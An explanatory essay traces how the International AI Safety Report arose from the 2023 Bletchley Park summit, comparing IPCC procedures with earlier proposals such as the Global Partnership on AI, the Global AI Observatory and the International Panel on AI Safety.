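# How the International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

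## What is an IPCC-style panel, and how does it differ from a commissioned report?

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they carry, and how well anyone can test for those risks or reduce them. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in his field. The British government commissioned it in November 2023 as the "State of the Science" report. It became the International Scientific Report in 2024 and has had its present title since January 2025.

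On 26 October 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that he would propose "a truly global expert panel" inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which governments assess climate science. On 2 November, his government instead announced that it had commissioned a single report under a single chair. No government has published a full account of what happened between the two announcements.

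The occasion for the announcement was the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included government leaders, ministers, and people from industry, universities and civil society. Sunak had invited China, and acknowledged in his speech that some would have preferred to leave it out.

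The summit focused on "frontier AI", its term for the most capable AI models of the time that could handle many kinds of task. In practice these were the newest systems from a handful of companies. The British summary lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as leading developers. Which models count as frontier changes over time, and participants expected considerably more powerful ones within a year. The focus on frontier AI leaves out a lot of AI that already affects people. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives recommendation algorithms and facial recognition as examples.

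### How the IPCC works

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. According to the IPCC's *Report of the First Session*, delegates met in Geneva from 9 to 11 November that year and set up three working groups. The UN General Assembly endorsed the new body in December. According to the IPCC's official history, its first task was to review the science of climate change, its social and economic impact, and the possible responses.

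The IPCC's members are 195 governments, and any state in the UN or the WMO may take part (IPCC, 2024). The "panel" is the meeting of their representatives, which decides by consensus on the budget, the rules and the outline of every report. The governments elect a Bureau of 34 scientists for each cycle of reports, and hundreds more scientists write the reports as volunteers.

A secretariat in Geneva organises the meetings, and technical support units provide much of the practical help for authors. According to the IPCC, France hosts support for the working group on physical science, the Netherlands and Singapore for impacts and adaptation, and the United States and Malaysia for cutting emissions. It is therefore not unusual for a state to host the staff of a global assessment, but in the IPCC several states share the job, and the whole membership sets the rules that the hosts work under.

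The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess published studies, and their reports should inform policy without prescribing it. Under the procedures that the IPCC (2013) first adopted in 1999 and has amended several times since, a working group's report goes through six stages:

1. A scoping meeting drafts an outline. The Panel then decides whether to have a report at all, and agrees its scope, schedule and budget.
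2. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate experts. The bureau of the working group selects the authors from these lists and may add people it knows through their publications. It has to aim for a range of scientific views and a spread of regions, normally with two or more authors from developing countries.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it, normally for eight weeks. Governments receive this draft for information only.
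4. A second draft goes to governments and experts together, for at least eight weeks. Each government sends one integrated set of comments. Review editors, who may not be authors of the chapter in question, check that the authors deal with what comes in.
5. The authors prepare a final draft. Governments send a last round of written comments on the summary for policymakers, the short version for ministers and officials.
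6. Government delegates meet, usually for a week, and go through the summary line by line until they agree on it. Because every government may attend this session, the full Panel cannot alter the summary afterwards.

The IPCC uses the word "approval" only for the summary, which governments agree on line by line. The chapters behind it receive "acceptance", which means that governments consider them comprehensive and balanced but have not debated each line. The cover of an accepted volume must include the words "but not approved in detail". Governments therefore control the summary much more tightly than the chapters. The longer part of the synthesis report that closes each assessment cycle goes through "adoption", in which governments agree on the text section by section.

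In *Governmental Approval*, Kari De Pryck draws on years of watching these sessions and attributes much of the IPCC's standing with policymakers to them. Governments that have agreed to a sentence are generally expected not to dispute it later in UN climate negotiations. Most government comments also make the summary clearer, but problems arise when a country's interests are at stake. De Pryck's cases make it hard to believe the 2007 claim by John Houghton, a former Bureau member, that no change to a summary had ever had political reasons. In one case, governments fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income group because it bore on the negotiations for the Paris climate agreement. Some authors complained afterwards that the result was a summary *by* policymakers. Approval also commits governments to little. After the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States asked for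 a note in the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, although the first report, in 1990, came much sooner after the Panel's founding. The current, seventh cycle began in July 2023. Its first product, a special report on cities, will not go before the Panel until March 2027, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026).

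Governments control the schedule of IPCC reports as well as the wording, and lately they have been unable to agree on a schedule. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 that ended without dates for the three main reports, the sixth such failure in a row. Some governments wanted all three in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wanted some of them later. Reuters, in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), quoted Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, as saying that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive" of scientists from poorer countries. It also quoted an IPCC editor, Lisa Schipper, who suspected some countries of stalling. The same article reports that the United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, quit in January 2026, but still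 gives the number of members as 195. On 4 December the governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported.

The run of failed meetings is good evidence of how much power the members have over the process, but it started in 2024, too late to have influenced British motives in 2023. British officials could, however, have known at the time how long a cycle usually takes.

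### Four questions about any assessment

Here, a commissioned report means one that a single government orders from a named chair without founding an organisation. Four questions show how this differs from the IPCC.

| | IPCC | Typical commissioned report |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the process? | The member governments together | The government that orders the report |
| Who writes? | Volunteer scientists, whom a working group's bureau selects after governments and others make nominations | A chair whom the government appoints, with a team of experts |
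| Who approves the text? | Governments: the summary line by line, the chapters as a whole | The chair, usually after taking advice |
| How long does the mandate last? | Indefinitely, in cycles of five to seven years | Until publication, unless the government renews it |

The right-hand column is looser than the other because commissioned reports have no common rulebook. A government could, for instance, keep the final say over the text, but Britain did not do so in the Bletchley case. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group. According to Pouget and colleagues, Britain set the procedures unilaterally, gave the chair full editorial control and fixed an initial mandate of one year.

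The four answers don't have to go together. The Bletchley report has an advisory panel with representatives of the participating countries, as one might expect of an intergovernmental body. IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, belongs to its member states and submits its summaries to them, but it forms and dissolves working groups as needed, and its members usually scrutinise the text less closely than the IPCC's do. "IPCC-style" is therefore vague. Someone who uses it may want government ownership, line-by-line approval, or just a large group of respected scientists. Sunak's speech settled only who would nominate the experts.

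Pouget and colleagues argue that involving policymakers in the drafting helps them accept the findings, but also slows the work and can dilute it. They think this risk of dilution is greatest where the science is most uncertain, as when authors estimate the likelihood of future scenarios. Much of the debate about frontier AI is about how likely such scenarios are.

### One disputed sentence

Suppose an IPCC for AI existed, with the IPCC's rules unchanged, and its authors wanted their summary to say, "It is unlikely, but possible, that humanity will lose control of advanced AI." That opinion is close to Sunak's. In his speech, he placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and added that some experts think it will never happen.

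A government that wants to keep loss of control out of the report perhaps has its best chance before drafting begins. The Panel agrees the outline by consensus, so a delegation can hold out against a chapter or bullet point on the subject. De Pryck reports that climate delegates have tried this with terms as basic as "fossil fuel". Authors could still address the subject to some extent without a heading, because an outline leaves them some freedom within each topic, but the finished report has to conform to the work plan that governments agreed.

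If the heading stays, a sceptical government can then nominate sceptical researchers, though the working group's bureau chooses the authors. The authors must set out any rival view that has significant scientific support, so the chapter would probably gain a passage on why some researchers dismiss the scenario. Reviewers would also challenge the word "unlikely". The IPCC's guidance to authors gives such words fixed meanings, and "unlikely" covers any probability up to 33%. Some readers might find that range alarming, and others might doubt that anyone can put a number on an event with no precedent.

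In the second review, the government can object in writing, call the sentence speculation and ask for its removal. The authors must consider the comment but may reject it, and the IPCC later publishes both the comment and their reply. Authors also use these comments to work out what governments won't accept, and De Pryck notes that this can lead them to censor themselves before the approval session opens.

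At the session, the sentence passes if nobody asks to speak. If delegates object, the authors respond from the podium and may offer another wording, such as "Some experts consider it possible that humanity will lose control of advanced AI." That wording is accurate but much weaker, because it drops the estimate of likelihood. If the objections remain, the chair of the session can send the objectors into a huddle, an informal talk at the back of the hall. When more countries are in dispute, the chair is more likely to form a contact group, a formal side meeting led by two government delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Contact groups can last for days, and the wording they agree on goes back to the full meeting.

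If the governments can't agree on a sentence, the summary or the minutes can note the disagreement, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence. Under the rules, no single government can delete it. The IPCC's principles (2013) commit its members to "all best endeavours to reach consensus" and, if that fails, to explaining their differences and recording them on request. In practice, a determined delegation can probably prolong the negotiation until the others accept a bland version, or drop the sentence, to end the talks.

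The authors have some leverage, because changing their text without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Delegates once came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. The authors threatened to resign, which made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative", according to the philosopher John Broome, one of the authors. Deleting a passage does not by itself remove the point from the underlying chapter, although authors must correct a chapter where it conflicts with the approved summary.

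Under the Bletchley terms, a sentence in the report needs only the chair's consent. Governments' nominees can object and put their dissent on record. Pouget and colleagues recount that Ireland's representative published a short note of concern that the general tone of the May 2024 interim version was "excessively negative". As chair, Bengio decided whether to change the tone.

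## Who called for an "IPCC for AI" before the summit?

French President Emmanuel Macron wanted an IPCC for AI before Sunak did, and proposed one in March 2018 when he presented his country's AI strategy, according to the United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. Canada took up the idea with France, and after two years of negotiation it became the Global Partnership on AI, which had no duty to assess the state of research. Britain was a founding member, so its officials had already seen one such plan lose the assessment role that made it resemble the IPCC.

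### How the panel became a partnership

In June 2018, Canadian and French ministers called for an "international study group" in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). Its members would include government experts and people from science, industry and civil society. Supported by a small permanent structure, the group would independently analyse scientific, technical and economic information.

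By December the study group had become the International Panel on AI. Its mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was to "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members" and use them to guide policy. Besides the technology, the panel was to consider economic change, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity. Suggested topics ranged from data privacy to the future of work.

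The following May, ministers described the planned organisation, which would have a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and an annual meeting of experts. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019), Germany, Italy, India, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the European Union had expressed interest. The United States was the only G7 country not on the list. Participants would have to commit to a list of values that included protecting democratic institutions, a requirement that the IPCC does not have and that China would have had trouble meeting.

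Canada and France meant to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. Instead, the G7 promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" and to share research results. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) reproduces the passage, which repeats phrases from the 2018 statement but omits the group that was supposed to do the work.

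By October the plan had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI. Malik Ghallab, a French researcher organising a conference to prepare its agenda, discussed it in a CNRS Le Journal interview, *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*. He said the IPCC had inspired the partnership, but the partnership would probably work differently, with a council of government representatives and a secretariat at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A month later, Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) described a draft in which a ruling council that included ministers would oversee the expert groups. Japan had expressed interest in May but was not taking part in the negotiations. Its vice minister for innovation policy, Koichi Akaishi, said the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment".

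The United States did not join the partnership until May 2020. The Trump administration had objected that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope had persuaded it to join (*US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*). The administration had worked to make clear that the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The Global Government Forum reported in *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) that Kratsios also saw the partnership as a check on China's approach to AI.

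Fourteen countries and the EU announced the partnership's creation on 15 June 2020. Their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2020) repeats the 2018 commitment to human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth almost word for word, but omits the reports and assessments at members' request. The experts would instead carry out "practical projects" in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montréal and Paris would support them.

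Andrew Wyckoff, who ran the OECD's science and technology department during the negotiations, partly explains this in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). He recalls that the United States and some large European governments insisted from the start that governments would make AI policy elsewhere, in places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that the partnership would supply practical tools for carrying it out. Kratsios's statements at the time support this.

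Wyckoff also writes that the name changed because the United States joined and the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. The dates don't fit, because Ghallab and Macron were using the new name in October 2019, seven months before the United States joined. American negotiators could have asked for the change before the United States agreed to join. But Wyckoff is the only witness for the climate motive, and he also dates the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 a year too early.

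Neither man explains why the assessments had to be dropped. The IPCC sets no standards and makes no policy, so the partnership could have met the American condition and still reviewed research. Perhaps the other governments also preferred projects, or perhaps no one defended the assessments once the talks turned to tools. The surviving texts show only that the duty was removed between 2018 and 2020.

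The partnership struggled afterwards, partly because two countries controlled so much of it. In a piece published by Brookings, Wyckoff complains that the centres in Montréal and Paris organised practically all the substantive work, which left other members with little sense of ownership. Governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's research centre, so the budget was unstable and staff kept leaving. Some experts had joined expecting to make policy recommendations, then learned that this wasn't their job. Wyckoff thinks a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. Wyckoff is a former OECD official and has reason to like that outcome, but his points about money and ownership are specific enough to take seriously.

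### The calls of 2023

The Global Partnership thus left undone the job Macron had described in 2018, and the popularity of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, revived interest in it. On 6 July 2023, *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* proposed a body modelled partly on the IPCC. Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, and Thomas Malone of MIT wrote it with colleagues from research groups such as the Collective Intelligence Project and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

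The observatory would have had six jobs:

- keep a standard database of incidents involving AI, such as its use in making dangerous pathogens;
- register the systems with the largest social and economic effects, and ideally set rules for outside access to models;
- collect basic facts about spending, uses and where the work takes place;
- run working groups on the effects of AI on jobs, education, media and health care;
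- offer governments options for regulation, including model laws;
- publish an annual report, with scenarios for technologies likely to arrive within two or three years.

Only the proposal's working groups and annual report look much like the IPCC. The rest is closer to a statistics office, a public register and a legal advice service. Mulgan and his co-authors wanted the observatory to focus on facts rather than prescription, which is hard to reconcile with drafting model laws. They took one important rule from the IPCC, that member organisations nominate the contributors, but the members would include universities and scientific bodies as well as governments. They also wanted the observatory to work much faster than the IPCC, take in contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens, and possibly reward whistleblowers.

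Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the idea much more prominence in her State of the Union speech on 13 September. She praised the IPCC for bringing the latest science to policymakers and called for a similar body on the risks and benefits of AI that would include scientists, technology companies and independent experts. She didn't say who would appoint them or whether governments would approve what they wrote. Her proposal differed from the IPCC, which has no seats for companies.

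The next calls came from two industry leaders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and were running competing companies by 2023. On 19 October, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), a *Financial Times* article by Suleyman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked the coming British summit to back an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). Five days later, the *Guardian* published an interview in which Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that international oversight of AI should start with something like the IPCC. He hoped that an international safety research laboratory modelled on CERN would follow, and perhaps one day an auditing body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis therefore saw the panel as a first step towards much stronger oversight, while Suleyman and Schmidt argued that it would be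 useful in itself and that governments should have it before they regulated much further.

### The International Panel on AI Safety

On 27 October the Carnegie Endowment published Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, a short outline of the panel with seven authors. Two of them ran companies whose models the panel would assess. Suleyman was then chief executive of Inflection AI, and Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic. Schmidt had chaired the US National Security Commission on AI since leaving Google. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was the president of Carnegie, Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Ian Bremmer headed Eurasia Group, which advises on political risk. Philip Zelikow, a historian, had directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission.

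They set out seven design principles:

1. *Global engagement.* Experts should come from around the world, so that responsible governments and companies everywhere trust the research.
2. *Science-led and expert-driven.* The analysis should rest on evidence and be free of commercial bias, while drawing on knowledge from companies, universities, governments and civil society.
3. *Focused.* The panel should deal with safety and security, and leave other questions to other bodies.
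4. *Impartial.* It should protect companies' intellectual property, so that all the major players are comfortable sharing detailed information.
5. *Minimal entanglement with politics.* It should not acquire any power to regulate or make policy.
6. *Internationally recognised benchmarks.* It should develop tests and measures of progress in AI that countries accept.
7. *Independent.* It should have stable funding that leaves its analysis free.

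The fourth principle uses the idea of impartiality in a strange way, to mean mostly that companies can trust the panel with their secrets. Most people would expect an impartial panel to weigh rival opinions fairly or to keep its distance from the companies it studies.

The panel would regularly evaluate AI's capabilities, direction and risks, and estimate when particular milestones might arrive. The outline says this would "initially" be "a purely fact-finding exercise". Suleyman and Schmidt are firmer in the *Financial Times* article, arguing that the panel can avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role by staying out of both policy proposals and primary research. It would still "keep tabs on" technical and policy solutions, as the IPCC does.

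That promise on policy is reasonably clear, but the one on research is less so, because Suleyman and colleagues also wanted the panel to help produce metrics where no agreed ones existed. Designing a good test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, for example, is research, and fairly contentious. The IPCC can rely on a large literature of published measurements, but in 2023 an AI panel would have had to help create some of the evidence it summarised.

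Much of the remaining evidence belonged to companies. The article proposed making the panel "a trusted body to report into", which would create expectations about what companies should share even before any law required it. If a company refused full access, the panel would gather whatever was public. Embarrassment could push some companies to report, since one that kept quiet while its rivals reported would stand out. But the company with the most worrying test results would have the most reason to keep quiet, and the panel could not compel it to report. Mulgan and his co-authors trusted companies less, and proposed access rules and rewards for whistleblowers.

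Despite its similar name, IPAIS also differed from the IPCC in having no panel of government delegates. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that it would work "in the same way" as the IPCC, with computer scientists and researchers in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but government delegates control the organization. Suleyman and Schmidt could reasonably prefer to leave out the delegates, but government approval also helps the IPCC's findings win acceptance, and neither the article nor the outline proposes anything to replace it.

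The outline lists long-term funding, broad international support, the governance structure and protection against politicisation as matters for further discussion. These cover most of what a government would need to know before it joined. A government could agree with all seven principles and still not know who would appoint or dismiss the scientists, or whether China would have a seat.

Carnegie had by then been working with the British for some time. Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, published a week after the summit, that Carnegie staff had worked with the UK "behind the scenes" to support parts of the event. He said Carnegie had been at the forefront of arguing for an international panel of experts, had helped sketch out an AI institute, and had argued for an international commitment to test models before release. Cuéllar attended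 the final closed session with Sunak and was well placed to know what Carnegie did. But he was describing the success of an organisation he headed, and he named no officials, meetings or documents. His article is good evidence that Carnegie put the idea to the British government, but weak evidence of how much difference that made.

The order of publication doesn't show where Sunak got the idea either. He proposed his expert panel a week after the *Financial Times* article and a day before the seven principles appeared, but his officials could have seen drafts, or taken the idea from von der Leyen, Mulgan or their own experience with the Global Partnership. His plan was closer to the observatory and the IPCC than to IPAIS in that he wanted participating countries and organisations to nominate the experts.

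### The objections, and how well the proposals answered them

The oldest complaint was that AI has no settled science to summarise. Eline Chivot made it against the Franco-Canadian plan in December 2018, in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI" Will Only Set Back Global Cooperation on AI*, published on the website of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She argued that the IPCC's approach may suit climate change, "where there is an objective truth", but could not resolve ethical questions about how AI changes society or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for technological progress. She wanted the G7 to focus on joint research instead.

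The United Nations University article defended the comparison, arguing that AI resembles climate change in being complex, uncertain and ambiguous, and that a panel could supply a base of facts and benchmarks. Both sides have a point, but about different parts of the subject. Chivot's criticism is strong against a panel with a mandate to consider cultural diversity and geopolitics, but much weaker against IPAIS, which would have studied what models could do and how they might fail. Those questions have answers, even if no one has found them yet. The weakest part of IPAIS was its plan to estimate timelines, because experts disagree widely about them and no existing measurements can settle the argument.

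The OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* suggests that even a panel's agreement on what nobody knows would help decision-makers who fear doing too little or too much. Access to the science may be the harder problem. According to the same article, industry produced 51 of the most notable models in 2023 and academia 15. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later wrote that scientific rigour calls for peer-reviewed research, but that a panel limited to such research misses the companies' latest information.

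The second objection was that AI company leaders were helping to shape the body that would judge their products. In a *Noema* essay about the observatory, Mulgan and Siddarth wrote that the major corporations wanted to control the agenda and minimise restrictions on their plans, while calling for regulation in public. They were writing about the industry in general rather than IPAIS, but the criticism fits that proposal because two of its seven authors were AI chief executives. *Nature* had already raised the worry about capture in 2019, when *International AI ethics panel must be independent* urged France and Canada to shield their panel from undue influence.

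The IPAIS proposal partly addressed the risk of company influence by calling for independent funding and analysis free of commercial bias. The companies also knew things no one else did, so a panel without them would have been badly informed. But the outline contains no rule on conflicts of interest. It doesn't bar company staff from writing about their employers' models or specify whether companies could fund the panel. The IPCC's founders, by contrast, didn't have to ask oil companies for most of their data. I expect any government that took the proposal seriously would have wanted conflict-of-interest rules first.

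Some critics thought a panel would entrench one view of risk. Soon after the summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. It accused the IPCC of pessimism, groupthink, and letting governments fill author teams with scientists who share their politics. The institute expected an AI panel to do the same, and thought it might even approve new models before they went on sale. The IPAIS outline doesn't support that last fear, because its fifth principle rules out regulatory power. The charge about author teams is also too strong, because governments can nominate IPCC authors but don't choose them.

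The worry about a single view of risk is better founded than the institute's examples, and people with very different politics shared it. Mulgan and Siddarth complained that "wild claims of existential risk" had distracted politicians and the media. At the summit itself, Cuéllar heard delegates ask others not to neglect bias, disinformation and lost jobs. IPAIS would have settled this dispute in its founding principles by declaring safety and security the most urgent problem before its scientists had assessed anything. Its defenders could reply that a narrow panel is cheaper and quicker, and that other bodies can study the labour market. That is a reasonable reply if those bodies exist and governments give them similar attention.

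The last objection was that a panel would delay national regulation, and the *Financial Times* article gave grounds for it. Suleyman and Schmidt warned against charging "head first into over-regulating" and wanted lawmakers to understand AI before they tried to manage it. A company that wanted to avoid new laws could repeat that argument for years, since there is always more to understand. In 2019 the Trump administration had feared the opposite, that an international panel would bring regulation sooner.

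Mulgan and his co-authors also put knowledge first, calling their observatory a necessary condition for more serious regulation. Von der Leyen didn't think Europe had to wait for a global panel before regulating. In the speech in which she called for one, she also urged the EU to adopt its AI Act as soon as possible. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the law that December, when no such panel existed.

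## What did the British government propose in October 2023?

In early October 2023, British officials played down the idea that the summit would create a new international organisation. The Guardian had seen a draft agenda that mentioned an "AI Safety Institute", which would help national security agencies evaluate the most capable models. But on 3 October Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, wrote on X that the event was not about setting up an international institution for the risks of cutting-edge AI. The trade publication Computing covers both the agenda and the post in *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. According to Greenberg's *Collaboration is Key to UK Gov's AI Safety Summit*, Clifford expected that "most countries will want to develop their own capabilities", particularly for evaluating models.

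Clifford was talking mostly about testing models, which takes specialist staff, computing power and access to company systems. A group of scientists that summarises research needs much less, so his remarks were compatible with an expert panel, though less so with a body copied from the IPCC.

On 4 September, the government had published five objectives for the summit, and none of them mentioned a panel or a report. The closest was "a forward process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety". The UK Government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), adds that the summit should complement existing international work, not duplicate it. When Britain announced the summit in June, some critics complained that it added another process to a crowded field, according to *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) from Chatham House,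 an international affairs think tank. Chatham House saw a particular need to coordinate with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders had once meant it to be the IPCC for AI.

### The papers of 16 October

In a document that circulated among the summit's guests in mid-October, Britain proposed a panel of academics from different countries, who would compile an annual "state of the science" report on AI safety. Each country at the summit would nominate its own experts, who would summarise existing research without producing their own. The document accompanied a draft communiqué dated 16 October, in which countries would jointly recognise that frontier AI could do "significant, even catastrophic, harm". *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described both papers for Bloomberg on 19 October.

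The British panel would review only existing research, a limit taken from the IPCC. This gave it a narrower role than IPAIS, whose proposers wanted it to help develop new tests and measures of AI progress.

An annual report, though, would have been very hard to produce under IPCC rules. The two main rounds of outside review alone take about sixteen weeks. A panel could perhaps fit the whole procedure into a year if its authors wrote very fast, but they would have to start again as soon as they finished. The British government must have had a shorter procedure in mind, or had not yet thought about procedure.

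Under the British plan, as Bloomberg described it, each country's nominees would simply join the panel. In the IPCC, a working group's bureau chooses among the governments' nominees. The British plan would therefore have given governments more direct control over who wrote the report than they have in the IPCC, although it gave them no stated control over the text. Nobody would have been responsible for the panel's mix of expertise. If 28 governments had each picked a machine-learning professor, the panel would have had no biologist to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

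The restriction to academics would have kept company staff from assessing their own employers' products, but it would also have excluded many of the people who knew the newest models best.

Bloomberg places the panel in the accompanying document and does not mention it when describing the draft communiqué. Officials wanted to settle the communiqué's wording by 25 October. If the panel stayed outside that text, a country could agree to the statement on risks without accepting a particular design for the panel. Another person familiar with the discussions told Milligan and Deutsch that Britain also wanted follow-up meetings every six months, so governments would have met twice for every edition of the report.

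Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that the panel would be a rotating group, loosely modelled on the IPCC and separate from the planned AI Safety Institute. The IPCC also changes its authors with each cycle, but its permanent staff carry experience from one cycle to the next. An annual report by a changing group would need permanent staff even more, but no account of the plan from that month names an office that would employ them.

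It matters that the panel was separate from the institute, because the two would have needed different kinds of trust. The panel could show its sources to anyone, since it would summarise published work. Testing unreleased models would make the institute depend on companies' secrets, which Britain was unlikely to share with everyone invited to the summit.

### The speech of 26 October

Sunak made the proposal public in a few sentences of a long speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He first said he hoped countries would agree a statement on AI risks at Bletchley, then added that their shared understanding would have to keep up with AI's rapid development. He wanted to "take inspiration" from the IPCC, "which was set up to reach an international scientific consensus", so he would propose a "truly global expert panel" to write a report on the state of AI science.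 The countries and organisations at the summit would nominate its members.

In this passage, Sunak took the IPCC's purpose as his model. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) again said that the idea was inspired by the way the IPCC was set up to reach scientific consensus. He did not mention member governments, an approval session or a permanent office on either occasion. Without government delegates, a panel could at most have produced a consensus among scientists, which governments would have remained free to dispute.

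Sunak didn't mention a treaty either, but we can infer little from that because the IPCC doesn't rest on one. His omission of approval and staff is more significant, although a prime minister would be unlikely to cover rules of procedure in a speech about the future of humanity. The omission is stronger evidence when considered with Clifford's post and the papers of 16 October. The full papers are not public, so they may have contained rules that Bloomberg left out.

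Sunak's speech also differed from those papers by referring to "a" report and leaving out the word "annual". He said a panel was needed so that understanding could keep pace with the technology. That reason makes little sense for a single report, so he probably still had a series in mind, but he did not commit anyone to producing one.

The other change was the addition of "organisations". Sunak did not say in the speech which organisations he meant. If he meant bodies such as the UN or the OECD, he was following the IPCC, which lets observer organisations nominate experts. But AI companies were attending too, and on a literal reading they could have nominated members of a panel that would assess the risks of their products. The proposal also no longer included the word "academics", which might have kept company staff out. Earlier in the speech, Sunak had said that the public should not rely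 on companies "marking their own homework". He was talking about safety tests, but the same worry applies to a company's nominee who summarises those tests.

"Truly global" was also generous. Any UN member can join the IPCC, whereas Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley, and Bloomberg expected guests from 28 countries. Britain did invite China. The London Weekly's *Rishi Sunak unveils vision for new global AI safety initiatives* presents Chinese representation as the difference between the new body and the Global Partnership. The article gives no source for this, but the difference follows from the nomination rule if China attended. The Global Partnership's members had to commit to a list of democratic values, while the British plan, as far as anyone has described it, required only attendance.

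Sunak was much more definite about the AI Safety Institute than about the panel. He announced that Britain would establish the institute and said the government had already invested £100 million in an AI safety taskforce. The panel had no budget or host, and he planned to propose it the following week.

| | IPCC | British plan, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Any state in the UN or the WMO | Countries at the summit and, in the speech, organisations |
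| Who picks the experts | A working group's bureau, from nominations and its own knowledge | The countries and organisations that nominate them |
| Evidence | Published research | Existing research |
| Timing | Cycles of five to seven years | Annual in the papers, unstated in the speech |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None mentioned |
| Permanent staff | A secretariat in Geneva | None mentioned |

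The British plan resembles the IPCC most in its evidence and in having governments help choose experts. No known version proposed the IPCC's full structure, but the comparison gave a thinly described idea the prestige of a well-known institution and encouraged people to fill in the gaps. On the day of the speech, Gill (2023) wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, published by the think tank Institute for Government, that Sunak had proposed the IPCC as a model for the panel. Gill imagined the UK three years later at the forefront of an "IPCC-style international network and secretariat". Sunak had not mentioned a secretariat, but Gill's reading was reasonable because "establish" and "panel" both suggest a lasting body, and most people associate the IPCC with more than a literature review.

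### A British forerunner

On 25 October, the day before the speech, the British government published its own literature review, *Frontier AI*, as a discussion paper for the summit. It released two other reports at the same time. One drew on sources including intelligence assessments to describe how generative AI could help attackers up to 2025. The other, by the Government Office for Science, set out scenarios for AI up to 2030. More than 50 experts contributed to those scenarios, "often with unreasonable deadlines", as GO-Science (2023) acknowledged. That work ran from April to September, so it started before Britain had announced the summit.

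The discussion paper is close to what the panel was supposed to write. It reviews other people's research and has more than 270 notes. It first covers what frontier models could do and how those abilities might improve, then the difficulty of testing whether a model is safe. It sorts the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and calls the result "by no means conclusive".

They were often careful about the limits of the evidence. On biological weapons, for example, they cited studies in which models gave instructions for obtaining dangerous materials, but noted that the studies did not yet control for what a person could find with an ordinary web search, so it was unclear whether the models added anything. On human-level AI, they cited surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of it by 2035 at more than 10%. They added that critics had challenged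 these surveys and that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect such systems within twenty years. They described catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

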